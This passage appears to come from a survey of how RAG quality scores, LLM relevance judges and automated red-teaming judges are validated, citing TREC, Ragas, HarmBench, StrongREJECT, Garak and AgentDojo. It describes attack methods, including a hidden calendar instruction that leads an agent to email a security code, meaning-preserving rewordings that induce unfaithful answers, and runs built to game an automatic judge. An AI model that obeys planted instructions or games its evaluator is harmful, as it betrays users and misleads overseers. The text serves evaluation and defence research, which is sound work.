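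| Recall at 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | Labels for every relevant passage in the collection |
| nDCG at 5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 | Grades for the same passages |

Of the six measures, only context precision and nDCG depend on the order of the retrieved pages. None penalises repetition, and five improve when the retriever returns the same page five times, even though the copies add no new information.

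Duplicates are common in real collections. In *UMBRELA*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) reused human labels from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems organised by NIST. The 2022 edition of one search task had about 386,000 published labels because the organisers had copied each label to near-identical passages. Upadhyay and colleagues removed the near-duplicates, which left about 23,500 labels.

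### Who labels the passages

Recall at *k* and nDCG require knowing every relevant passage, which is impossible in a large collection. TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, for example, used a collection of 113.5 million passages. TREC's organisers therefore pool the top results of all competing systems and have assessors label only those. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2024 pool contained the top 20 passages from each of 77 submissions. Assessors never saw relevant passages that ranked outside the top 20 in every submission, so measured recall can be higher than true recall.

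Retrieval was scored with nDCG at 20 because a RAG system might pass 20 passages to the model. Most questions had more than 20 relevant passages, so nDCG at 100 was also used. Recall at 100 was included because a retriever's results usually go to a second program for reordering, which can't recover a passage that the retriever missed.

Judging even a pool of passages takes a lot of labour. In 2024, NIST's assessors completed 27 questions by the fully manual method, averaging 332 passages per question. A language model labelled the pools for all 301 questions.

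The labelling software is UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of a method that Microsoft had used for its search engine Bing since late 2022. It gives GPT-4o a question and a passage and asks for a grade:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the question;
- 1: it seems related but does not answer the question;
- 2: it has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material;
- 3: it is devoted to the question and contains the exact answer.

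The prompt then breaks the task into steps. The model considers what the searcher probably wants, measures how well the passage matches that intent, measures its trustworthiness, and weighs these aspects to choose a whole-number score. The model receives no graded examples and must return only the score, so a developer can't tell how much the trust step contributed.

Small changes in wording alter what a grade means. For the 2024 track, the organisers redefined grade 3 so that a passage devoted to the question needs only "a partial or complete answer". If a user asked how far apart to space doses and what the daily limit was, a page that explained only the spacing could now receive the top grade. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) keeps the original wording but changes the model, testing other large models and smaller open ones.

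The organisers also tried two ways of splitting the work between UMBRELA and the human assessors. In one, UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0 and the assessors labelled the rest without seeing its grades. In the other, the assessors saw the grades and could change them. Either way, the assessors had about 40% fewer passages to read. UMBRELA's labels alone ranked the competing systems in much the same order as the assessors' labels did, though the assessors were generally stricter. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) nevertheless concludes that models can't replace human assessors, partly because the two often pick out different parts of a document as useful.

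For 2025, the track replaced short questions with requests of several sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how two language models split each request into as many as ten parts and people then corrected the list. A passage that covers one part earns a grade of 2, two or three parts earn 3, and four or more earn 4. A related passage that covers none earns 1. Under the prompt for automatic labelling, coverage must be detailed, and a passage loses one grade for some irrelevant material or two for a lot.

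Suppose a patient asks how much paracetamol to take, how long to wait between doses, whether ibuprofen is safe with it, and whether alcohol is. Passage 2 covers two parts of the request and gets a grade of 3, while passage 4 covers one part and gets a 2. Passage 5 also covers one part, but it includes irrelevant advice about food, so the prompt would lower its grade from 2 to 1. The grades depend on how someone divided the request into parts, much as faithfulness scores depend on how a model splits the answer.

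The 2025 prompt has no trust step. This may make little difference, because the earlier prompt gave the model only the question and the passage text, with no separate information about the author, publisher or date. The model could judge trustworthiness only from the wording and what it already knew. A leaflet devoted to the daily limit that clearly states it as 8 g fits the description of grade 3, unless the model recognises the figure as wrong.

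If that leaflet replaced passage 2 and received the same grade, precision, recall and nDCG would not change. Context recall would fall, because the leaflet doesn't support the pharmacist's claim of 4 g. If the retriever returned the leaflet alongside passage 2, context recall would stay at 0.75, since the correct figure would still be in the context.

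## How closely do the quality scores match human judgement?

Es and colleagues found no public dataset that combined questions, contexts and answers with human ratings, so they built WikiEval to test Ragas. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, which were too recent to be in ChatGPT's training data. They had ChatGPT write a question from each page's introduction, then answer it with that introduction as context.

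They then made a worse alternative for each metric to detect. For faithfulness, they had ChatGPT answer again without seeing the page. For answer relevance, they told it to answer "in an incomplete manner". For context relevance, they padded the page's introduction with sentences from other pages that link to that page. Two annotators chose the better item in each pair. They agreed in about 95% of cases on faithfulness and context relevance and about 90% on answer relevance, and settled the rest by discussion.

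The table gives the share of pairs in which each method preferred the same item as the annotators. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT rates each item from 0 to 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT picks the better item | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

### How much WikiEval can show

The faithfulness test was easy. ChatGPT wrote one answer in each pair without the page and had no other information about the events, so the two answers usually differed a great deal. Ispas and colleagues compared the published result with a metric that only counts how many of an answer's words also appear in the context. Its accuracy was 0.96, against 0.95 for Ragas. In *TRUE*, word overlap did little better than guessing when texts shared most of their words but differed in meaning. The Ragas result therefore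 shows that it can distinguish an answer based on the page from one written without it, but not that it can detect an error such as 8 g in place of 4 g.

Fifty pairs are also too few to reliably separate methods with similar agreement. An agreement of 0.70 on 50 pairs has a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.81, which includes the 0.63 that direct rating achieved. The gap between the two methods is three or four pairs. The evidence for faithfulness is stronger, since its interval is about 0.85 to 0.98, well above the 0.72 for direct rating.

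Ties can change the result more than the choice of method does. If a judge gives both answers a score of 1, a tester has to decide how to count the tie. Ispas and colleagues tried counting ties as losses, half points and wins. With one way of reading its verdicts, a small Llama 3 model scored 0.72, 0.89 or 1.00 depending on the rule. A larger Llama 3 model produced few ties and scored between 0.94 and 0.96. Es and colleagues did not explain how they handled ties between Ragas scores, so Ispas and colleagues assumed that the published 0.95 was the best case.

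A developer usually has to judge one answer against a pass mark rather than compare two answers. Ispas and colleagues found that word overlap scored faithful answers above 0.5 but gave many unfaithful ones middling scores, so the two groups' scores overlapped. A metric can therefore pick the better of two answers nearly every time and still be of little use for deciding whether a single answer should be released.

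### Statement by statement

The validation study in *ragR* comes closer to ordinary use. For this study, 30 questions were written on each of three documents: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media in education, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o mini answered the questions and also acted as the judge. Two annotators labelled the same passages and statements without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's. The table shows the agreement on faithfulness.

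| Document | Statements | Annotators with each other | Judge with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 131 | 95.4% (kappa 0.604) | 90.1% (kappa 0.257) |
| Policy brief | 175 | 95.4% (kappa 0.615) | 93.1% (kappa −0.010) |
| *Alice* | 77 | 96.1% (kappa 0.749) | 90.3% (kappa 0.303) |

The kappas are less reassuring than the percentages. The published figures for the policy brief are enough to work out the underlying counts. One annotator marked 7 of the 175 statements as unsupported, and the other marked the same 7 and 8 more. The judge marked only one statement, which both annotators had accepted, so it missed all 15 that either of them had marked. It still agreed with them 93.1% of the time because nearly all the statements were supported. A judge that approved every statement would have agreed slightly more often, 93.7% of the time.

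*ragR* attributes the low kappas to this imbalance and also reports Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates. AC1 for faithfulness was between 0.885 and 0.926, which *ragR* describes as very strong agreement. The judge and the annotators did rarely disagree. But developers use faithfulness scores to find unsupported claims, and kappa is low because the judge and the annotators rarely flagged the same ones. All 90 questions were answerable from the documents, so the sample contains too few unsupported claims to measure the judge's detection rate with any precision.

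Context precision gives a clearer comparison because the annotators marked many passages as useful and many others as not useful. Kappa ranged from 0.594 to 0.724 between the judge and the annotators, and from 0.892 to 0.934 between the two annotators. The judge's average score was also higher than the annotators' on all three documents.

For answer relevance, the annotators gave full marks to all 60 answers about the textbook and the policy brief, but the judge rated nine of them lower. In the study's only other set, the answers about *Alice*, the annotators marked down a few answers, and the judge marked down different ones.

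The judge's average scores matched human scores more closely than its individual scores did. Over the 30 questions on each document, its mean faithfulness score was within 0.09 of the human mean. On single questions about the textbook, the two scores differed by 0.155 on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean, so the judge's scores are more reliable for evaluating a whole system than for evaluating any one answer.

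### Metrics that disagree with one another

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested six sets of metrics on four datasets, using 37 language models and five decoding methods (ways of choosing each next word). They compared the metrics with human judgement only on older responses in two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, because the new text that the 37 models wrote had no human labels. They used the new text to compare the metrics with one another and to study the effects of model size, training and decoding.

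Agreement was scored from 0 to 1 on five subsets of the labelled responses. Random guessing would score 0.50 for metrics that return a number and 0.50 to 0.56 for those that return a yes or no. GPT-4 as a judge averaged 0.74 and beat guessing on every subset, with scores from 0.66 to 0.84. The only other single metric to beat guessing on every subset generates questions from the response and checks the answers against the source, but its margin was narrow on two subsets, where it scored 0.54 and 0.56. A classifier trained on dialogue scored up to 0.83 on similar dialogue, but only 0.49 and 0.53 on HaluEval. A trained consistency evaluator averaged 0.50. An ensemble of five metrics averaged 0.72 and beat GPT-4 on two subsets by a wide margin.

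These averages can't show which of two metrics with close scores is better, because Kulkarni and colleagues used weighted F1 for yes-or-no metrics and the area under the precision-recall curve for numeric ones, and the two measures are not interchangeable. Their broader finding, that the rank correlations between metrics were mostly weak or absent, is more secure. On Begin, GPT-4 and the consistency evaluator had a moderate negative correlation, so a developer who switched from one to the other could reverse the ranking of some responses.

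Some apparent successes came from skewed labels, much as in *ragR*. Most responses in two of the Begin subsets were hallucinations. The consistency evaluator and an embedding-based metric labelled every response in those subsets a hallucination, so their correct verdicts largely matched those of better metrics.

Malin and colleagues similarly find, in their review of summarisation, question answering and translation, that LLM evaluators commonly correlate best with human judgement, while word overlap correlates poorly. Neither work shows that the best available judge is accurate enough for a particular use.

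### Current results on harder claims

*MiniCheck*'s test data grew into a public leaderboard, LLM-AggreFact, for which people have labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a document. The maintainers have added a dataset since the original paper, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives the standings on 15 November 2026, when the test set held 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. The best published average was 79.5% balanced accuracy, from a model called nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson's own checker, which combines three models, scored 79.51%. They sell the checker and do not name the three models, but they have released its verdicts so anyone can verify the score.

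The added dataset appears to be RAGTruth, since the other ten contain 12,949 claims, the same number as the original test set. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes RAGTruth as particularly relevant to hallucination in RAG. On the other ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%. GPT-4 scored 75.3% in 2024, so newer models have gained about three points in two years.

Results vary greatly between datasets. On ExpertQA, which contains questions and answers curated by experts, the six leading published systems scored between 59.0% and 60.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. For a hospital with similar questions, the overall average is weak evidence that these systems would be accurate.

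Balanced accuracy also does not show how many of a checker's rejections are wrong. On RAGTruth, Hobbs and Hinson's checker accepted 84.9% of the supported claims and rejected 90.8% of the unsupported ones, a balanced accuracy of 87.8%. But only 1,269 of the 16,371 claims were unsupported. The checker rejected about 1,150 of these and about 2,280 supported claims, so roughly two out of three rejections were wrong.

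Another dataset pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, which are typically accurate apart from one wrong detail. It contains 57 unsupported summaries. One of the three component models, reading each summary as a whole, caught 21 of them, while the combined checker caught 33. Some of the gain came from checking one sentence at a time, which isolates a wrong detail. This qualifies the earlier finding, from tests on single claims, that splitting adds little accuracy. However, the sample is small, and the combined checker had advantages besides splitting.

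*FaithBench* (2024) reports a much lower figure, with hallucination detectors reaching only around 50% accuracy on summaries by ten language models. The figure is low partly because of how the dataset was selected. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes it as ten summaries for each of 75 articles, chosen because detectors disagreed about them most. If half the detectors call a summary faithful and half do not, their average accuracy on it is 50% whether or not it is faithful. *FaithBench* acknowledges that it contains only challenging samples and that its rankings may not hold for ordinary ones. The later paper reports 71.9% balanced accuracy for a prompted judge built on a model with 7 billion parameters, so an automated judge can still classify many of the hard cases correctly.

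*FaithBench* also makes a distinction that the Ragas formula lacks. Its annotators labelled an addition "unwanted" if it was contradictory or unsupported, but "benign" if it was absent from the article and supported by general knowledge. The paracetamol answer's warning about liver damage would be benign. Whether a scorer agrees with people about such a claim depends on whether they were asked if the claim is supported by the source or if it is unwanted.

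*FActBench* (2025) compares automatic scores with those of medical experts. The automatic methods checked each text against its source and then against outside information.

| Task | Medical experts | Entailment model | Language model that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 84.0 | 85.4 | 96.9 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 87.3 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Text written without a source | 62.7 | 31.6 | 88.2 |

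The entailment model's scores were close to the experts' when the text had a source, but about half as high when it had none. The language model's scores were too high on every task, and it gave full marks to the answers from retrieved documents. These scores are averages, so even a close match doesn't show that a method and the experts flagged the same claims.

WikiEval, LLM-AggreFact and *FaithBench* are all in English. A developer who uses the same judge in another language, as Ros and colleagues did in Khmer, would need to collect human labels in that language before relying on these agreement figures.

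### Relevance labels and system rankings

Researchers who study search ask two questions about automatic relevance labels: whether a model gives a passage the same label as a person, and whether the model's labels put competing systems in the same order. Cohen's kappa usually measures the former. For the latter, they use Kendall's tau. Take every pair of systems, let *C* be the number of pairs that both sets of labels put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties,

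τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. With 46 systems, there are 1,035 pairs, so a tau of 0.90 would mean that about 52 pairs appear in opposite order in the two rankings.

Early agreement on single labels was low. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with the assessors of a 2021 TREC track and found a kappa of 0.26 on binary relevance labels. Human labels are far from a perfect standard too, since two sets of them in an earlier TREC experiment had a kappa of only 0.52. Yet those two sets produced similar rankings of the competing systems, with a tau of about 0.90.

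Later models rank systems with similar consistency. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports that studies typically find a tau above 0.85 between rankings from human and model labels. In *LLMJudge* (2024), a challenge in which teams submitted automatic labels, the submissions had similar taus but widely varying kappas. *Judging the Judges* (2025), which analyses the collected labels, finds the same pattern and warns that methods can rank systems alike while systematically scoring them too high or too low.

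In TREC's 2025 track, the best entries for relevance judgement reached an agreement fraction of only 0.30 to 0.34 with NIST's assessors. This measure counts ties separately, so it isn't comparable with kappa, but Upadhyay and colleagues describe the agreement as limited. Ranking the 46 retrieval systems by the organisers' own labels, which came from an ensemble of language models, nevertheless gave much the same order as ranking them by the assessors' labels, with the same two systems at the top. The scores were more scattered for individual requests, and the assessors had time for only 22 requests.

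Poor labels can produce a good ranking because each system's score averages over many of them, up to 660 for nDCG at 30 over 22 requests. If the labelling model rates some passages too high and others too low, many of the errors cancel. If it rates every passage too high, all the systems' scores rise together. This works only if the errors are unrelated to which system retrieved the passage.

The scores themselves can still differ substantially from human ones. The 2025 track also measured how many essential facts each answer fully stated. The assessors edited a list of these facts, and then either they or GPT-4.1 checked the answers against it. GPT-4.1 gave higher scores than the assessors did to all 20 systems that were checked both ways. The assessors gave their top two systems 0.39 and 0.37, while GPT-4.1 gave them 0.48 and 0.50, reversing their order. A developer requiring a score of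 at least 0.45 would have accepted both systems based on GPT-4.1's checks but rejected both based on the assessors'.

### When a system is tuned to its judge

A language model that labels passages for relevance does the same work as a re-ranker, the program that reorders a retriever's results. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tests existing re-rankers as judges. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) treats the overlap as a reason to distrust language models as judges. If a developer orders passages with the same model that later labels them, the system will score well even where the model is wrong. The errors then favour that system, so averaging no longer removes them.

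One team at TREC's 2024 track, WaterlooClarke, submitted runs designed to subvert automatic labelling. It had a language model judge the passages and used those judgements as the final ranking. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that LLM judges favoured LLM-based rankers even without such intent. When scored with human labels, some "oracle" rankers, which had access to those labels, came out ahead of the LLM-based rankers. LLM judges put every LLM-based ranker ahead of those oracles.

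Defenders of automatic labels can reply that no judge is perfect and that the standard should be how well people agree with each other. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* finds that labels from language models reach a tau close to or above the roughly 0.90 between two sets of human labels. An ensemble also makes it harder to tune a system to one judge, and the 2025 results offer modest evidence for this. The ensemble included a Qwen3 model, and one of the organisers' own retrieval systems used a Qwen3 re-ranker, yet that system ranked seventh under both the assessors' labels and the ensemble's.

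The reply is convincing for systems that nobody has tuned to the judge. A high tau across varied systems shows that most pairs keep their order, but the judge can still seriously misjudge the few systems that share a model with it, and these may be near the top. Tau also describes only past entries, and developers can optimise for a labelling method once it is published. The same bias could also affect faithfulness scores, since GPT-4o mini judged its own answers in the *ragR* study. Fresh human labels on a sample of each new system's results would expose such a bias, and developers can also use them to correct the automatic scores.

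None of these studies set out to test its scorer on source documents written to deceive. WaterlooClarke's runs came closest to an attack, but they only reordered existing passages. WikiEval took its contexts from Wikipedia, *ragR* used two reference texts and a novel, and TREC searched a fixed collection that may contain misleading pages but none planted for the test. The agreement figures therefore describe ordinary documents and mostly accidental errors. Someone who plants a false leaflet can rewrite it until a judge accepts it, and an error rate measured on ordinary text doesn't measure how often that would succeed.

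## How does a red-teaming pipeline decide that an attack succeeded?

An automated red-teaming pipeline measures an attack success rate (ASR) over a list of harmful goals. A generator writes one or more attack prompts for each goal, the target model responds, and a judge marks each response as a success or a failure. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) standardised these steps so that testers could compare attacks and defences. It has 510 goals, of which 400 use text alone and 110 include an image.

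Settings that look minor can change the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues found that the maximum length of the target's response could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge searched for set phrases. A short limit may cut off a response before the model refuses. HarmBench fixes the limit at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier papers used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, so readers could not compare their success rates. The number of attempts allowed per goal also affects the rate.

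### When the judge also steers the attack

In the simplest pipeline, a judge scores finished responses, and the attack success rate (ASR) is calculated directly from its verdicts. In other pipelines, the generator also receives a score after each attempt and uses it to produce the next one. A yes-or-no verdict gives the generator little guidance, because near misses and complete failures both score 0. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses a graded score instead. Its judge checks each response against five yes-or-no criteria and adds up the results. A separate yes-or-no verdict determines the reported ASR.

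Using the same judge to guide the search for attacks and to score the final results inflates the attack success rate. A search that keeps the highest-scoring responses also keeps those the judge overrated, so the judge makes more errors on the selected responses than on ordinary ones. Mazeika and colleagues found several papers that reported success on the same metric their attacks had optimised. HarmBench therefore keeps the final classifier out of the search. It also reserves 410 of its goals for the final test and 100 for development.

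### What each kind of judge measures

The simplest method is to search the response for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". The attack counts as a failure if the response contains one of them and as a success otherwise. This rule only checks whether the model refused in familiar words, so it is a poor guide to whether the attacker got anything useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The original paper had shown the start of a response that appeared to give instructions for making a bomb. When Souly and colleagues read full responses, they found no actionable information about explosives.

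Safety classifiers check whether a text breaks a policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is a language model trained at Meta to read a conversation and a list of prohibited categories, then return "safe" or "unsafe" and the categories violated. The original list had six categories, including violence and hate, illegal weapons, and criminal planning. The classifier can assess the user's message and the assistant's reply separately, because an innocent question may receive an answer that suggests a crime. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo.

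During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the violated categories from the list and changed the correct label to "safe". This taught the classifier to apply only the categories it was given. The same response can therefore be classified as unsafe under one company's policy and safe under another's. The verdict also doesn't depend on what the attacker wanted. If the patients' assistant repeats a limit of 8 g from a planted leaflet, the attack has worked, but a wrong dose doesn't fit any of the six categories well.

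The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, receives both the attacker's goal and the response, so it can reject a response that is harmful but unrelated to the goal. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* describes the classifier's agreement with human judgement as comparable to GPT-4's. For goals involving copyrighted text, HarmBench uses a separate program that detects copying by comparing hashes, or digital fingerprints.

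An LLM judge with a rubric can measure whatever the rubric describes. Souly and colleagues list rubrics that ask whether the model refused, how harmful the response is, and how far it violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines. Their own rubric, StrongREJECT, measures how useful the response would be to the attacker. The judge receives the forbidden request and the response, writes out its reasoning, and gives three scores, which combine as

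score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the response from 1 to 5 on how specific and how convincing it is, and the software rescales each rating to between 0 and 1. If a response doesn't refuse and gets ratings of 4 and 3, these become 0.75 and 0.5, and the score is their average, 0.625. A cheerful reply with no information gets the lowest rating on both and scores 0, the same as a refusal.

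The formula has no term for accuracy, so detailed but false instructions can score highly if the judge rates them as convincing. An average StrongREJECT score also differs from an ASR. If three responses score 0.625, 0.25 and 0, their average is 0.29, but the ASR is 33% if scores above 0.5 count as successes and 67% if the threshold is 0.2.

The next table applies these definitions to five imaginary responses to a request for code that breaks into a company's network. Three of them are based on tests that Mazeika and colleagues used to screen classifiers: a refusal that turns into compliance, a harmless paragraph, and harmful text on another subject. They found that many earlier classifiers failed these tests. The entries show how each judge would rule if it applied its criterion correctly.

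| Response | Refusal phrases | Safety classifier | HarmBench classifier | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises, then gives working code | Failure | Unsafe | Success | High |
| Agrees happily but gives no code | Success | Probably safe | Failure | 0 |
| Gives a recipe for soup | Success | Safe | Failure | 0 |
| Explains how to steal a car | Success | Unsafe | Failure | Near 0 |
| Gives detailed code that doesn't work | Success | Unsafe | Probably success | High if convincing |

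Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges with the median rating of five people on 1,361 responses, using a scale from 0 to 1. Matching refusal phrases overrated responses by 0.484 on average, compared with 0.013 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.012 for the StrongREJECT rubric. Refusal matching also tended to rank the 17 attack methods in the wrong order, and its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.394. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that attacks that get past a model's refusals tend to make its answers worse.

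The people in this comparison judged an attack's success by how useful the response would be to an attacker, which is also what StrongREJECT is meant to measure, so the comparison favours StrongREJECT over judges with other criteria. StrongREJECT's average bias is low, but its errors on individual responses are larger. On responses that people rated above zero, its scores were off by 0.196 on average.

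### The same response with a different verdict

A vulnerability scanner is a program that runs the whole pipeline, from launching a library of attacks to reporting an ASR for each category. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much these rates depend on the judge. They ran 25 attack categories from Garak, a widely used open-source scanner, against three models and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Garak's own judges, 82% of which are fixed rules, and a general-purpose judge built on Grok-4.1 both labelled the responses. In one example, a keyword rule counted a refusal as a successful attack, while an LLM judge correctly identified it as a refusal.

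For each category, they calculated the disagreement rate:

D = responses with different verdicts / all responses.

D ranged from 1.3% to 97% across the 25 categories. It was above 5% in 22 of them and above 50% in six. Two judges' ASRs can differ by at most D, and they differ by less when disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. A high D therefore means that the ASR may depend on the judge, but it doesn't show by how much.

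To estimate which judge was right, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the responses in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's judges agreed with GPT-5.2's labels 72% of the time and the Grok judge 89%. For malware requests, agreement was 20.7% for Garak's judge and 95.3% for Grok. In the Misleading category, Garak's judge agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 2% of responses, so its rule was apparently measuring something close to the opposite of what GPT-5.2 measured.

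Fixed rules were better in four categories, and a developer doesn't have to replace every rule. Agreement peaked at 89.9% when Erez and colleagues replaced 17 of Garak's judges, and fell to 89.3% when they replaced them all. Full replacement added $5.25 to the cost of a scan. A majority vote among three LLM judges agreed with GPT-5.2 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than Grok alone.

These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.2, another language model, which may share the Grok judge's mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted the attack as a success and the researcher had not. The study gives strong evidence that verdicts change with the judge, but weaker evidence about how accurate the better judge is.

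Practitioners have similar doubts. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse sets of attack prompts. One combined keyword matching, StrongREJECT and his own judge because he didn't trust any of them alone. He considered keyword matching easy to bypass and had found that StrongREJECT could give different scores for the same prompt. Another complained that researchers adopt LLM judges without first testing whether they suit the task.

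Most of the practitioners trusted human judgement more, but only eight reported using it in their evaluations. There are often too many responses for people to review. One practitioner, for example, had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Some responses are also hard for people to label. The practitioners were unsure how to classify a response that refuses and then complies, or one that gives fictional bomb-making instructions. Two found it hard to decide whether a response that printed a singer's lyrics violated copyright and so counted as a successful attack.

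### When an unfaithful answer is the goal

A pipeline can also use a quality score to decide whether an attack succeeded. Sharma and colleagues test whether a model that answers a question faithfully still does so when someone rewords the question but keeps the context the same. An attack succeeds if the original answer was faithful, the new answer is not, and the two questions mean the same thing.

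An LLM judge checks the last condition by testing whether each question entails the other. For example, a user might ask how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day. Asking for the most a healthy adult may take in 24 hours preserves the meaning. Asking about a healthy adult who weighs less than 50 kg adds a condition, so a different answer would not count as a successful attack.

Sharma and colleagues report three measures:

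- clean accuracy = faithful answers to the original questions / all questions;
- adversarial accuracy = faithful answers to equivalent rewordings / all questions;
- ASR = answers that changed from faithful to unfaithful under an equivalent rewording / answers that were faithful originally.

The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini under the more successful of two automated search methods.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | ASR |
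|---|---|---|---|
| FailSafeQA (financial documents) | 0.940 | 0.720 | 0.250 |
| ANAH-v2 (general topics) | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| FaithEval (deliberately false contexts) | 0.720 | 0.220 | 0.703 |

On FaithEval, accuracy fell by 50 percentage points, but the attack success rate (ASR) is 70.3% because it counts only questions that the model first answered faithfully. Adversarial accuracy can also exaggerate the damage, because if a rewording changes a question's meaning, it counts the question as a loss even when the answer is faithful. The ASR doesn't count such a case as a successful attack.

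The FaithEval result needs careful interpretation because its contexts contradict common knowledge. If the context were the false leaflet, a rewording that changed the model's answer from 8 g to 4 g would count as a successful attack, even though 8 g is dangerous and 4 g is correct. The rates of about 25% on the other two datasets are better evidence that rewording makes answers worse.

In a test of harmful requests, a refusal means that the attack failed, but Sharma and colleagues count it as a loss of faithfulness if the context contains the answer. In about 23% of the successful attacks on closed models, the model refused, hedged or claimed that it had too little information. Invalid reasoning from the evidence was more common, at 29% to 36%.

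The attack success rate (ASR) depends on two automated verdicts, on faithfulness and equivalence. Two people checked 150 examples, and their agreement with the automated judges was higher for faithfulness (kappas of 0.799 and 0.860) than for equivalence (0.680 and 0.639). Some of the counted successes may therefore come from questions whose meaning had changed.

### Measuring the attacks themselves

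An ASR is only as informative as the attacks behind it. Sharma and colleagues measure how natural each reworded question is by its perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts the text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log pₜ),

where *n* is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability the model gives to token *t* after reading those before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower values generally mean more natural text. On one model and dataset, one search method produced questions with a perplexity of 13,379, compared with 278 for another. Real users are unlikely to write questions like the former, so its success rate would show little about ordinary use.

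A set of attacks can also contain many versions of the same goal. In AdvBench, a popular set of 520 requests, Souly and colleagues found 24 that ask for instructions for making a bomb. A model vulnerable only to this request would have an ASR of 4.6%, compared with about 0.2% if the request appeared only once. A practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found the same problem in BeaverTails, another widely used set, where most entries reworded an action already on the list. Testers can detect repetition by comparing the embeddings of the requests, or reduce its effect by reporting a separate ASR for each type of harm.

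A diverse set of goals is of little use if they don't match the policy under test. Souly and colleagues compared the usage policies of several AI companies and chose six categories that all of them prohibited. They then confirmed that leading models refused each of their 313 requests when no attack was used. Some older sets would fail this check. One includes a request for ideas for using marijuana edibles, which GPT-4 readily answers, so a judge could credit an attack for an answer the model would have given anyway.

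The opposite problem is a goal that no model can achieve. One older set includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which models have presumably never seen. A failed attack on such a goal gives no information about the target's defences. Souly and colleagues avoided this by choosing requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour.

### Checking what an agent did

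An agent uses tools to act, for example by sending emails or paying bills, and then reports to the user in text. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's appointments, and one calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email a security code to a stranger. The agent sends the email, then gives the user an accurate, relevant and harmless summary. A judge that reads only the summary would miss the email and record a failed attack.

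*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this error by checking what the agent changed. Its simulated environments store emails, calendars, bank accounts and other records as data, called the environment's state. Each attacker goal has a security function, a short program that checks whether the agent achieved it. In the example, the function would look in the outbox for an email that sends the code to the stranger's address. Each user task has a utility function that checks whether the agent did what the user wanted, based on the agent's final text and the state before and after the run.

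AgentDojo's state checks always return the same result for the same run. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred them to an LLM judge partly because an injected instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack a judge that reads it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still relies on these checks for this reason.

The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals in four environments. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which produced 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases. By 2026, the benchmark had more than 900. It reports three rates:

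- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it;
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- targeted ASR, the share of test cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

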